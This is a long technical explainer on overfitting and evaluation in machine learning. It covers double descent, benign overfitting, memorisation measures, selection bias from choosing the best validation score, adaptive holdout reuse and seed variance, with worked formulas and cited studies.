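Longer training and greater size both give a network more opportunity to fit noise. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained versions of ResNet18, a common image network, at many widths up to the standard one. Each version trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with up to 20 percent of the labels changed to random wrong ones. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak, and fell again. The second fall contradicts the classical view, which predicts that held-out error will keep rising once a network is large enough to fit the errors in its labels.

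The peak came near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit all its training labels. Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error, and the threshold is where this number equals the size of the training set. Changes that made the data harder to fit, such as adding label noise or training examples, moved the peak towards larger networks.

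More training data usually lowered held-out error, but it also shifted the peak in that error, so in one set of translation models, some did worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000. Held-out error could also peak during training. In large networks trained with noisy labels, it fell, rose and fell again, and with 10 percent label noise it could end lower than its first minimum.

Label noise makes the peak much easier to see. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau, which grew into a peak as they added errors. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports a peak even with the original labels, and a larger one with 10 and 20 percent noise. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), networks learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. Their test error fell steadily with width when the labels were correct, but followed the double descent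 curve when 20 percent of the training labels were wrong. But Nakkiran and colleagues also found a peak without planted errors on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, as did *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022).

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to some three decades before it was named and shows that it also occurs in linear models. Developers can easily avoid it. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes it as appearing when they use neither early stopping nor regularisation, such as weight decay. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes a similar point and notes that the peak in test error is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size.

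When a team compares networks of different sizes, double descent can make a medium-sized one look unusually bad, but it does not make a network that fits noise look better than it is. Nakkiran and colleagues measured most of their test errors against correct labels, so the largest networks' good results were real. The wrong labels they planted were uniformly random, so test error measured against noisy labels follows the same curve over a smaller range.

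### How variance falls in very large networks

Yang and colleagues explained the second descent by measuring bias and variance separately. They split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves of 25,000 images, trained the same network on each, and estimated the variance as half the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions. They then subtracted the variance from the total squared error to get the squared bias, in which they included any noise in the test labels. They repeated the procedure with three random splits and with network widths from an eighth to four times the usual width.

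Bias fell steadily as the networks grew, consistent with the classical view, but variance rose at first and then fell. With the original labels, variance was small compared with bias, so total error simply decreased with width. Random labels in the training set raised the variance enough to produce a visible peak in total error. These results contradict the assumption that larger networks always have greater variance, but not the bias-variance decomposition itself.

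Yang and colleagues also derived this pattern for a simple linear network with correct labels and far more examples than input values. Its first layer is random and only the second layer learns. Let c be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input values. When regularisation is very weak and c is at most 1, their formulas reduce to

squared bias = (1 − c)²

variance = c(1 − c)

The variance is zero at c = 0, peaks at 0.25 when c = 0.5, and falls back to zero at c = 1. The total error is 1 − c, so it falls throughout even though variance rises over the first half of the range. Here the variance comes from the random first layer, not from label errors. Yang and colleagues considered the fall in variance in real networks unexplained and conjectured that regularisation caused it.

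Adding layers had a different effect from adding width. Deeper networks had somewhat higher variance and lower bias, and the change in bias was usually larger.

### When overfitting is benign

Researchers call overfitting benign when a model fits every noisy training label and still predicts new examples nearly as well as it could have without fitting the noise. Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts a number from one informative feature with variance 1, plus p junk features, which are random and unrelated to the label. With n training examples and p greater than n, many sets of weights reproduce every training label. Zhang and colleagues point out that for linear models, the standard training method finds a solution with small weights.

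That solution uses the informative feature for what the examples have in common and the junk features to reproduce the error in each label. A new example has different junk values, so the stored errors mostly cancel when the model adds them up. If the junk features are independent and normally distributed, the stored errors add roughly this much to the expected squared error:

s² × n / (p − n − 1)

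For n = 1,000 training examples, the cost depends heavily on p:

| Junk features | Added error |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | about 10 s² |
| 2,000 | about 1 s² |
| 100,000 | about 0.01 s² |

The model fits all 1,000 noisy labels in every row. Near the threshold, where p is barely larger than n, it needs extreme weights to do so, which produce large errors on new examples. With 2,000 junk features, the added error is the same as for a single nearest neighbour, and with 100,000 it is negligible. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in neural networks. At the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit the data, and fitting wrong labels ruins the overall pattern. A much larger network has many ways to fit the data, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels without ruining that pattern.

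A second condition for benign overfitting is that the junk features, taken together, must be weak compared with the informative signal. When p is much larger than n, the model keeps only a fraction n / (n + t) of the correct weight on the informative feature, where t is the total variance of the junk features. If each of 100,000 junk features has a variance of 0.0001, t is 10 and the model keeps 99 percent of the weight. If each has a variance of 1, t is 100,000 and the model keeps 1 percent, so it fits the training labels perfectly but has almost no predictive power on new data.

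A curve fitted to a few points shows a similar effect. In Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), a polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve. In networks, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* found that large models confidently predict the wrong label in a small region around each mislabelled training example. A leaked copy of a mislabelled picture falls within such a region, so a network can match the copy's wrong label while answering correctly almost everywhere else.

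Real networks often do not meet these conditions. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a network on MNIST with 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent wrong labels, and its final test accuracies were 85.5, 65.9, 43.0 and 20.0 percent. A model that gave each new digit the recorded label of a similar training digit would do almost as well, scoring about 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. None of these runs fitted every label, but a variant with a different optimiser fitted nearly all of them and lost about as much accuracy. The network had 670,000 weights for 60,000 digits, so a much wider one might have done better. Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy versions of MNIST needed more capacity to reach their best validation accuracy. They suggested that the extra capacity lets a network fit noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data.

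### Measuring memorisation directly

Two studies from 2026 measure memorisation directly instead of inferring it from a fall in test accuracy. Baygorrea and Gomes used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their memorisation term is the information a network's predictions contain about the recorded labels when the correct labels are known. Suppose some pictures of a 3 are labelled 7. The term is positive if the network predicts "7" more often for those pictures than for other 3s, and zero if its predictions for 3s do not depend on the recorded label.

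The term is part of an "information budget". For a given network, the variety in its predictions across all examples is the sum of four quantities:

- the uncertainty within individual predictions
- information about the correct label
- the memorisation term
- remaining differences between examples that share both labels

The memorisation term, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training digits after 200 epochs with 20 to 100 percent wrong labels. On test digits with freshly drawn label errors, it was between 0.014 and 0.031. These values came mostly from estimating the term on a finite sample. After Baygorrea and Gomes subtracted the level they got by shuffling the labels within each class, the term stayed within 0.0034 of zero in every run.

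The test result had to be near zero, as they acknowledge. When label errors on new examples depend only on the correct label and chance, no model can identify which of those examples have wrong labels. The measurement checks that the estimator works. The result could differ from zero if the errors followed a pattern in the images, as with the huskies in the snow, because a network could learn to predict those errors on new data.

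The simpler measure, the share of wrong training labels that a network reproduces, can overstate how much the network has memorised. In one set of runs, Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40 percent of the images of each digit as the next digit up. After one epoch the network matched 21 percent of the wrong labels, but it would have matched 19 percent if its predictions had been unrelated to which images were mislabelled. It had learned that some 3s are labelled 4 but had not yet memorised which ones.

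Even a training set with no correct labels can contain information. When every label was a random wrong digit, the network learned which answer to avoid, and its clean test accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, far below chance. It would match about 11.1 percent of new labels corrupted in the same way, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the random labels were sometimes correct by chance, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, test accuracy was 10.1 percent.

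The other study does not need wrong labels in the task itself. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image a second, random label and added a small output layer, or head, to predict it. The head reads the network's internal representation of the image, but its training does not change the rest of the network. If the head can learn the random labels, the representation must contain enough detail to tell individual images apart.

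They tried this with a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, giving each of the 1.28 million images one of 100,000 random labels. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70 percent of them correctly. Its accuracy began to rise slightly before training and test accuracy separated, around epoch 20. A head attached to an untrained network could not learn the labels, so the ability came from what the network had learned. The 70 percent figure depends on the number of random labels and the size of the head, so it is not an absolute measure of memorisation.

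Becker and colleagues then tested whether memorisation helps or harms by adding a penalty that discouraged the network from keeping the details the head relied on. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5 percent. They reported the best of several penalty strengths, which favours a lucky result, but the standard error on ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images is only about 0.2 points. The benefit disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels every epoch so that nothing could memorise them.

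On CIFAR-100 the same penalty lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged. The researchers attribute the difference to the amount of data. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, and some kinds of picture may appear just once or twice. A network that can't memorise those pictures may do worse on similar ones later. Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers trained networks on smaller fractions of ImageNet, the penalty no longer helped, although the networks memorised more. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few examples, the penalty left the network unable to recognise the rare classes. With planted label errors, by contrast, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

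This agrees with Feldman's argument that a model may need to memorise rare examples to do well on new ones like them. Memorising a rare but correctly labelled example can raise a validation score by improving the network. Signs of memorisation in a high-scoring network therefore don't by themselves show that the score is inflated.

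## Why the best of many scores is too high

A network that has memorised nothing can still have an inflated validation score if the team chose it for that score. The highest of several scores is biased upward, even though the score of any one candidate chosen in advance is unbiased.

Suppose the team trains two equally good networks and reports the higher of their scores. Across validation sets, the first network's score averages out to its true accuracy. The reported score is never lower than the first network's score and is higher on about half of the sets, so its average must exceed the networks' true accuracy. If both networks have a true accuracy of 90 percent and their chance errors on 1,000 photographs are independent, the reported score averages 90.5 percent.

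### The expected best of 100 scores

Suppose all 100 candidates have a true accuracy of 90 percent and their chance errors are independent. The best score falls below some value x only if all 100 scores do:

P(best score < x) = P(one score < x)^100

The probability that all 100 scores fall below x is one half when each score has a probability of 0.5^(1/100), or 0.993, of falling below x. On a bell curve, that point is 2.46 standard errors above the mean. The standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the median winning score is 92.3 percent. The average winning score is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard errors above the mean, or 92.4 percent. The selection bias is therefore 2.4 points, even though all the candidates are equally good.

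The team's winning score of 93 percent would take a little more luck than that. A network with a true accuracy of 90 percent has about a 0.06 percent chance of scoring 93 percent or more. The chance that at least one of 100 such networks does so is about 6 percent, and with 2,000 independent candidates it would be about 68 percent.

A simple formula limits the bias for any number of candidates k. Let Z be the chance error in a candidate's score, with standard error s, and let λ be any positive number. The quantity e^(λ × largest Z) is one of the k values of e^(λZ), so it can't exceed their sum. For a bell curve each of these values averages e^(λ²s²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(λ × average of the largest Z) is no greater than the average of e^(λ × largest Z). Taking logarithms gives

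λ × (average of the largest Z) ≤ ln k + λ²s²/2

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2 ln k) / s makes the limit as tight as possible:

selection bias ≤ s√(2 ln k)

For networks at 90 percent on 1,000 photographs, the limit compares with the expected bias as follows:

| Equally good, independent candidates | Expected bias | Limit s√(2 ln k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |
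| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 3.7 points | 4.1 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by only 1.3 points from 100 candidates to 10,000. The size of the validation set matters more, because using four times as many photographs halves s and therefore every figure in the table.

*GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) applies the same limit to a team that trains N networks and evaluates each at q checkpoints, so k = Nq. For 100 networks with 20 checkpoints each, the limit is 3.7 points. Pintelas and Livieris write that the bias grows "at least" at this rate, but the inequality only sets a maximum, and the true bias can be far smaller.

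### Correlated errors shrink the bias

Candidates tend to fail on the same hard photographs, so their scores rise and fall together. This shared luck averages to zero over many validation sets and does not help the winner beat the others, so selection bias comes only from the luck that differs between candidates.

If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the error that candidates do not share has a standard error of s√(1 − ρ), and the expected bias shrinks by the same factor, √(1 − ρ). For the 100 equal candidates, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected best score from 92.4 to 91.7 percent, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 90.8 percent. Two checkpoints from neighbouring epochs give the same answer for nearly all photographs, so 20 checkpoints of one network add much less bias than 20 separately trained networks.

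Correlation also makes luck a less likely explanation for a lone high score. With a correlation of 0.5, the unshared standard error is 0.67 points, so a network that scores 3 points above the average of the other networks is about 4.5 of these standard errors above it. Among 100 equally good candidates, one would score this high less than once in a thousand tries.

### How much of a lead is real

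Candidates are seldom equally good. Suppose their true accuracies follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of t. The variance of their scores is then t² + s², of which only t² comes from differences in quality. The expected true lead of a candidate over the average is therefore a fraction of its observed lead:

real share of the lead = t² / (t² + s²)

With t = 0.5 points and s = 0.95 points, this is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.90), or about 0.22. A network that scores 93 percent when the average is 90 leads by 3 points, of which about 0.65 is real. The best guess for its true accuracy is 90.65 percent, so the team should expect it to score about 2.3 points lower on an untouched test set. The formula needs no correction for the number of candidates, as long as t describes the group they came from.

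A larger share of the lead is real when the validation set is larger. With 10,000 photographs, s is 0.3 points and the share rises to 74 percent. The share also rises when the models' errors are correlated, because only the part of s that the models don't have in common affects the lead. With a correlation of 0.5 and 1,000 photographs, the share is 36 percent.

Choosing by score is still worthwhile. With t = 0.5 and independent errors, the top scorer among 100 candidates scores on average 2.7 points higher than the typical candidate, and its true accuracy is 0.6 points higher. Choosing the candidate with the highest true accuracy would have gained 1.25 points.

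### Choosing a candidate other than the top scorer

The shrinkage formula multiplies every lead by the same fraction, so it doesn't change the order of the candidates. If the team knows nothing else about them, the top scorer is still the best choice. The order can change when candidates come from different groups. A high score from a group of mostly poor networks may deserve less trust than a slightly lower score from a group that is usually good.

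*Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* (Ng, 1997) shows that it can be better not to choose the top scorer, even when all candidates come from the same randomised learning algorithm. This can happen when there are many candidates and noise has corrupted part of the validation data.

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 photographs, each with one of two possible labels, and 100 of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A perfect network, one that is always right, scores exactly 90.0 percent because it disagrees with those 100 labels. A network that gives the wrong answer on a random 1 percent of photographs averages 89.2 percent. However, its mistakes count as correct when they fall on wrongly labelled photographs, and about one such network in 800 beats 90.0 percent. If a team has 100 perfect networks and 5,000 of the weaker ones, about six of the weaker ones outscore every perfect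 one. The team then gets a weaker network by picking the top scorer, even though most of the networks that score exactly 90.0 percent are perfect.

A team would not normally know which rank to choose. Ng's method, LOOCVCV, selects a candidate using an efficient form of leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time. The selected candidate may score lower than the top scorer. In experiments on one task, the method consistently beat choosing the top scorer, even with fairly large validation sets.

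### When tuning overfits the validation data

Tuning hyperparameters is also a choice among candidates, but each step starts from the best settings found so far. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied how far this can go wrong. They began by applying the bias-variance decomposition to the selection criterion, meaning whatever score the developer tries to improve. For given hyperparameters, its expected squared error is

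(average score − true performance)² + variance of the score

Both averages are over the samples of data on which the developer might compute the score. Bias may do no harm when choosing a model, though developers often value an unbiased criterion. If every candidate's score is 5 points too low, the ranking is still right. Variance is more dangerous because it can put a poor candidate above a good one on the developer's sample. Cawley and Talbot therefore argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias, and that a slightly biased criterion with low variance can select better models than an unbiased one with high variance.

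Their main demonstration used artificial data, so they could calculate the true error of every model. The points came from four round clusters in a plane, two per class. The classifier was kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from a weighted combination of similarities to the training points. It had a separate scale setting for each of the two inputs and a regularisation strength setting.

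Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 samples of 64 points. For each sample, they tuned the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the error in four-fold cross-validation. Averaged over all samples, the cross-validation error fell throughout. The true test error fell at first but rose slowly after about 30 to 40 steps, because the tuning was by then fitting quirks of the 64 points. The classifier itself was suitable for the task, since with 4,096 training points and hyperparameters tuned on the true error, it reached an error rate of 12.50 percent, close to the lowest possible rate of about 12.38 percent.

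A second experiment kept the training set fixed and changed only the validation set. With 64 validation points, the selected models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted, depending on which points the researchers drew. Overfitting the validation data can thus produce a model that is too simple, which would show no unusual gap between training and test error. With 256 validation points, the selected settings were closer to the best ones, and bad outcomes were less common.

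To see whether the problem arises with real data, Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets, most of which they had split 100 times into training and test sets. One version used a single scale for all inputs. The other had a separate scale for each input, so its best possible settings could be no worse than those of the simpler version. The table gives average results for four datasets. The selection criterion is the sum of squared leave-one-out errors, so lower is better:

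| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs | Criterion, single scale | Criterion, separate scales | Test error, single scale | Test error, separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| german | 700 | 20 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

On eight of the 13 datasets, including the first three in the table, the flexible version had the better criterion value but the worse test error, so a developer who chose by the criterion would have picked the wrong version. The flexible version did significantly better on test data only for the image dataset, which also had the most training examples.

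These models had at most a few dozen hyperparameters and little data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large neural networks. The cause is general, however, and the researchers expect the problem to be worst when there are many hyperparameters to tune and few examples. They suggest tuning fewer hyperparameters, regularising them, stopping the tuning early, or averaging over several settings.

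Cawley and Talbot also examined the common practice of choosing hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then running cross-validation with those settings fixed. Each held-out part has already influenced the settings. Compared with choosing the settings afresh in every round, this lowered the estimated error on all 13 datasets, by as much as 1.2 points, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune. On the dataset with the largest bias, three competing classifiers differed by just 0.2 points when they tested the classifiers properly.

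A different shortcut was to choose settings on the first five splits of each dataset and use their median for all the splits. This made one of those three classifiers look significantly better than properly tested rivals, although a fair comparison had found no significant difference. One cause was that some of the test examples had also been used to choose the settings. Another was that a median of five choices is more stable than a single choice. The median settings therefore gave lower errors even on artificial data with no overlap between tuning and test examples, and a developer who tuned only once would not achieve those results.

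### Guarantees for a fixed list of models

If the team fixes its candidates before seeing any scores, it can use the union bound to calculate a margin that covers all of them. Under this bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, mentions a cartoon in which scientists test many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne until one passes the usual 5 percent threshold. If they tested five harmless colours, the chance of at least one false alarm would be at most 25 percent.

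For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that a score on n examples misses the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). By the union bound, the chance that any of M models misses by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to a failure probability d and solving for ε gives

margin = √( ln(2M/d) / (2n) )

With 1,000 photographs and d = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 points for one model and 6.4 points for 100. The 6.4-point margin is much wider than the expected bias of 2.4 points because it covers every candidate with 95 percent confidence and allows for any true accuracy, including 50 percent, where chance errors are largest.

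The margin grows slowly with M because M appears inside a logarithm. For 5,000 validation examples and a failure probability of about 0.7 percent, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a margin of 2.4 points for a single possible model and 4.7 points for 14 million.

### What changes when scores guide the next attempt

When a team reuses a validation set adaptively, M must include every model the team could have ended up with if the scores had been different, not just the models it trained. A team that chooses its next step based on each of 20 yes-or-no results has about a million possible paths.

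Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generalize this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If all the feedback the team has received fits into b bits, it can have taken at most 2^b forms. Each form determines the next model, so the union bound applies again. The margin is narrower when the feedback reveals less about the held-out split.

The following margins are for a team that tries 100 models on 1,000 photographs, with a failure probability of 5 percent:

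| Feedback after each model | Possible models | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 100 | 6.4 points |
| Whether it scored above 90 percent | about 10^30 | 19 points |
| The exact score | about 10^297 | 59 points |

A margin of 59 points guarantees nothing useful. That alone does not prove that exact scores are dangerous, since the union bound might simply be too pessimistic. But Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that someone can exploit them with a very simple procedure, at least for tasks with two labels:

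1. Submit k lists of random labels for the held-out examples and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 percent.
3. For each example, submit the label that most of the remaining lists give.

A random list is right on about half the examples. The lists that survive step 2 are right on slightly more than half, so each contains a little information about every held-out label. The majority vote combines this information. On 1,000 examples, 100 random lists produce a combined score of about 57 percent, and 1,000 lists produce about 71 percent. Picking the best single list would give about 54 percent with 100 lists and 55 percent with 1,000. On new examples, the combined list is right half the time.

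The inflation from this procedure grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the bias from picking the best of k fixed candidates grows roughly as √(ln k / n). Rounding the scores slightly does not prevent this inflation. Blum and Hardt prove that the procedure works even if every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 examples.

A developer could do something similar without meaning to. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who had 10,000 input variables and random labels, with 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 held out. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the strongest into one classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63 percent on both sets, although no classifier could do better than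 50 percent on new data. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had used the same data to choose the variables, even though checking variables on held-out data looks like good practice.

### Limiting what a score reveals

Held-out examples quickly become unreliable for evaluation if a team uses exact scores freely. According to *The Generic Holdout*, n examples may support exponentially many questions if all the questions are fixed in advance, but only a number proportional to n if each question depends on earlier answers. Two methods from 2015 allow more questions on the same data by revealing less information.

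The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues places an algorithm called Thresholdout between the team and the held-out split. The team can use the training set freely. When it requests a model's score, the algorithm compares the model's average scores on the training set and the held-out split. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score, so the team learns only that the model has not overfitted much. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It also adds random noise to the threshold. After returning a fixed number of noisy held-out scores, the algorithm stops answering.

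The noise makes the procedure satisfy differential privacy, a standard from research on protecting personal data. Changing any single held-out example barely changes the probability of any answer, so the answers reveal little about particular examples. Dwork and colleagues prove that this also limits overfitting. If changing one of n held-out examples changes any probability by at most a factor of e^ε, the resulting model overfits by more than ε with probability at most 6e^(−ε²n). For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.03, that is less than 0.1 percent.

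Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of the answers draw on its budget. In the simulation with random labels, it kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out split. When the researchers made 20 of the variables weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the researchers ran Thresholdout with less noise than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the idea can work in practice but does not confirm the guarantee.

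Large neural networks would quickly use up the budget if Thresholdout compared holdout accuracy with training accuracy. When a network scores 100 percent on its training set and 90 percent on held-out photographs, the gap exceeds a 4-point threshold every time. The theorem allows any other dataset to replace the training set, so a team could use an ordinary validation set for the comparison and reserve a second one for Thresholdout.

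Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where a public leaderboard shows each participant's best score. If a participant's new model beats their previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the participant cannot tell whether the new model was slightly better than the previous best or much worse.

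This greatly reduces the number of possible histories. If the Ladder reports scores in whole points and the best score starts at 88 percent, it can rise at most 12 times, however many models the participant submits. With 100 submissions, there are about 3 × 10^16 possible models instead of 10^297. The margin falls from 59 points to 14 for 1,000 photographs, and is 4.6 points for 10,000.

Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error after k submissions is at most of the order of (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln k / n), even for models fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). If a participant opens several accounts, the number of held-out examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number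 of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets its own margin, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. When they attacked it with random lists, using 4,000 held-out labels, the inflation was no greater than the luckiest of k random lists would produce. The same kind of attack badly inflated exact scores.

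They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on predicting the quality of photographs. The competition's public ranking had used 3,600 examples and nearly exact scores, which in theory left it open to severe overfitting. But the leading submissions did slightly worse on those examples than on the 8,400 that decided the final ranking, a difference chance could explain. With so little overfitting to correct, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking.

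All these guarantees are worst-case results that hold even for someone who uses every digit of every score to reconstruct the held-out labels. Most developers don't do this. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect already following the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues note that heavily reused benchmarks have shown less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. After a long history of adaptive reuse, a team can't rule out a badly inflated score by theory alone, but the reuse doesn't show that the score is inflated.

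## Experiments that measure lucky selection and leakage

In theory, heavily reusing a held-out split could inflate a score by anywhere from zero to tens of points. To measure the effect in practice, researchers have trained thousands of models, selected the highest-scoring ones, and tested them on data not used in the selection.

### Lucky seeds

Random seeds give the cleanest test of lucky selection, because nobody has a reason to expect one seed to beat another. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. The average accuracy was 90.02 percent, with a low of 89.01 and a high of 90.83. Picard remarks that the field treats a difference this large as grounds for publication. Training 500 seeds for twice as long still gave accuracies from 90.14 to 91.41 percent. On ImageNet, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained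 networks with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. That may understate the effect, because all the runs of a network began from the same pretrained weights.

Picard's best seed beat the average by 0.81 points, which is no more than chance would produce. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.89 points here. Picard nevertheless concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better. A single set of test images can't settle this, because a lucky network and a better one can both score high on it.

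In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. With the longest training, 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42 percent and some runs passed 95. Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best network on the first half did no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. If the scores followed a bell curve, that quarter led by about 0.27 points on the first half, so less than a tenth of the lead came from real differences between the networks.

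The reason is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2 percent of the networks and another by 60.7 percent. If success on one had nothing to do with success on the other, 21.97 percent of networks would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. Let e be the share of networks that misclassify a given image. With independent errors, the variance of the score across n test images is

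(1/n²) × sum of e(1 − e) over all images

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Images that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, add nothing to the sum, so the spread is smaller than the 0.23 points that the coin-toss formula gives for a single score at this accuracy. In the terms of the previous section, the scores of two seeds have a correlation of about 0.6.

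Since 0.149 is only slightly higher than 0.145, any real differences between the networks are small. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, which implies that true accuracy has a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. Even if a team could identify the truly best of 100 such networks, it would gain less than 0.1 points.

Seeds do matter when training is short or unstable. After four epochs, Jordan's scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected from independent errors, and networks that did well on one half of the test set tended to do well on the other. Real differences between networks also appeared when the learning rate was high enough to start lowering accuracy. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large is also unstable, and other researchers had obtained substantial gains by repeating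 it many times and keeping the best run. Jordan found real differences between BERT-large runs but very small ones between runs of the smaller BERT-base, where keeping the best run would only overfit the validation set. Seeds can also matter when the test data differ in kind from the training data, because networks that are equally accurate on familiar data can differ in true accuracy on the new kind.

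### When a search ends with a worse model

Hyperparameter settings usually differ in quality more than seeds do, so a search can improve a model and inflate its score at the same time. The search does harm if it discards a better model for one with a luckier score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define a measure of this harm. At each point in a search, call the setting with the best validation score so far the front-runner. Then

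overtuning = test error of the current front-runner − lowest test error of any front-runner so far

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test error of the first setting − lowest test error of any front-runner so far)

Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20 percent, a later front-runner has 15 percent, and the final one has 16 percent. Overtuning is 1 percentage point, and relative overtuning is 1/5 because the search lost a fifth of the improvement it had found. Relative overtuning above 1 means the final model is worse than the first one tried.

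Schneider and colleagues computed this for searches from seven published collections. Their percentages exclude about 38.5 percent of all runs, in which no front-runner improved on the first setting by at least 0.001, or 0.1 points of accuracy. The ratio means little when the denominator is that small. Of the remaining runs, about 60 percent showed no overtuning, 70 percent had a relative value below 0.1, and 10 percent had a value above 1, which they call severe. Severe cases therefore make up about 6 percent of all runs, but harm may be more common, because the excluded runs include those in which the first setting was the best front-runner and any later change could only make things worse. However, some of the severe cases involve small losses, since a search that could have gained only 0.2 points gets a value of 1 by losing those 0.2 points.

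Overtuning was almost absent in one collection but affected more than half the runs in two others. To find out why, the researchers analysed 14,400 random searches, each of 500 settings, on two-class datasets. The odds of overtuning were more than three times as high for a small neural network as for a regularised linear model. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds, and repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using one held-out split, cut them by almost 40 percent.

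Overtuning was slightly more likely with log loss than with accuracy, but when it occurred, it was less than half as large. Log loss depends on the probability that a model gives to the correct label, so it distinguishes between models that make the same predictions with different confidence.

Searches that used earlier scores to choose the next setting were not clearly worse than random search. Schneider and colleagues examined two such methods, both forms of Bayesian optimisation. Compared with random search, the methods raised the odds of some overtuning by 9 and 21 percent but reduced its typical size by about a quarter. One also produced slightly better models.

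A search can choose well even when the validation-test gap is large. In an example from the same paper, one setting has a validation error of 30 percent and a test error of 40 percent, and another has errors of 20 and 35 percent. The second setting has the larger gap, 15 points instead of 10, but it is the right choice because its test error is lower. The same can happen in real searches. One experiment drew a new held-out split for every setting and scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The gap grew by 0.055, but the chosen models were better by about 0.006. With new splits, chance affects each setting's score separately, which raises the best score, but one unrepresentative split can no longer skew the whole search.

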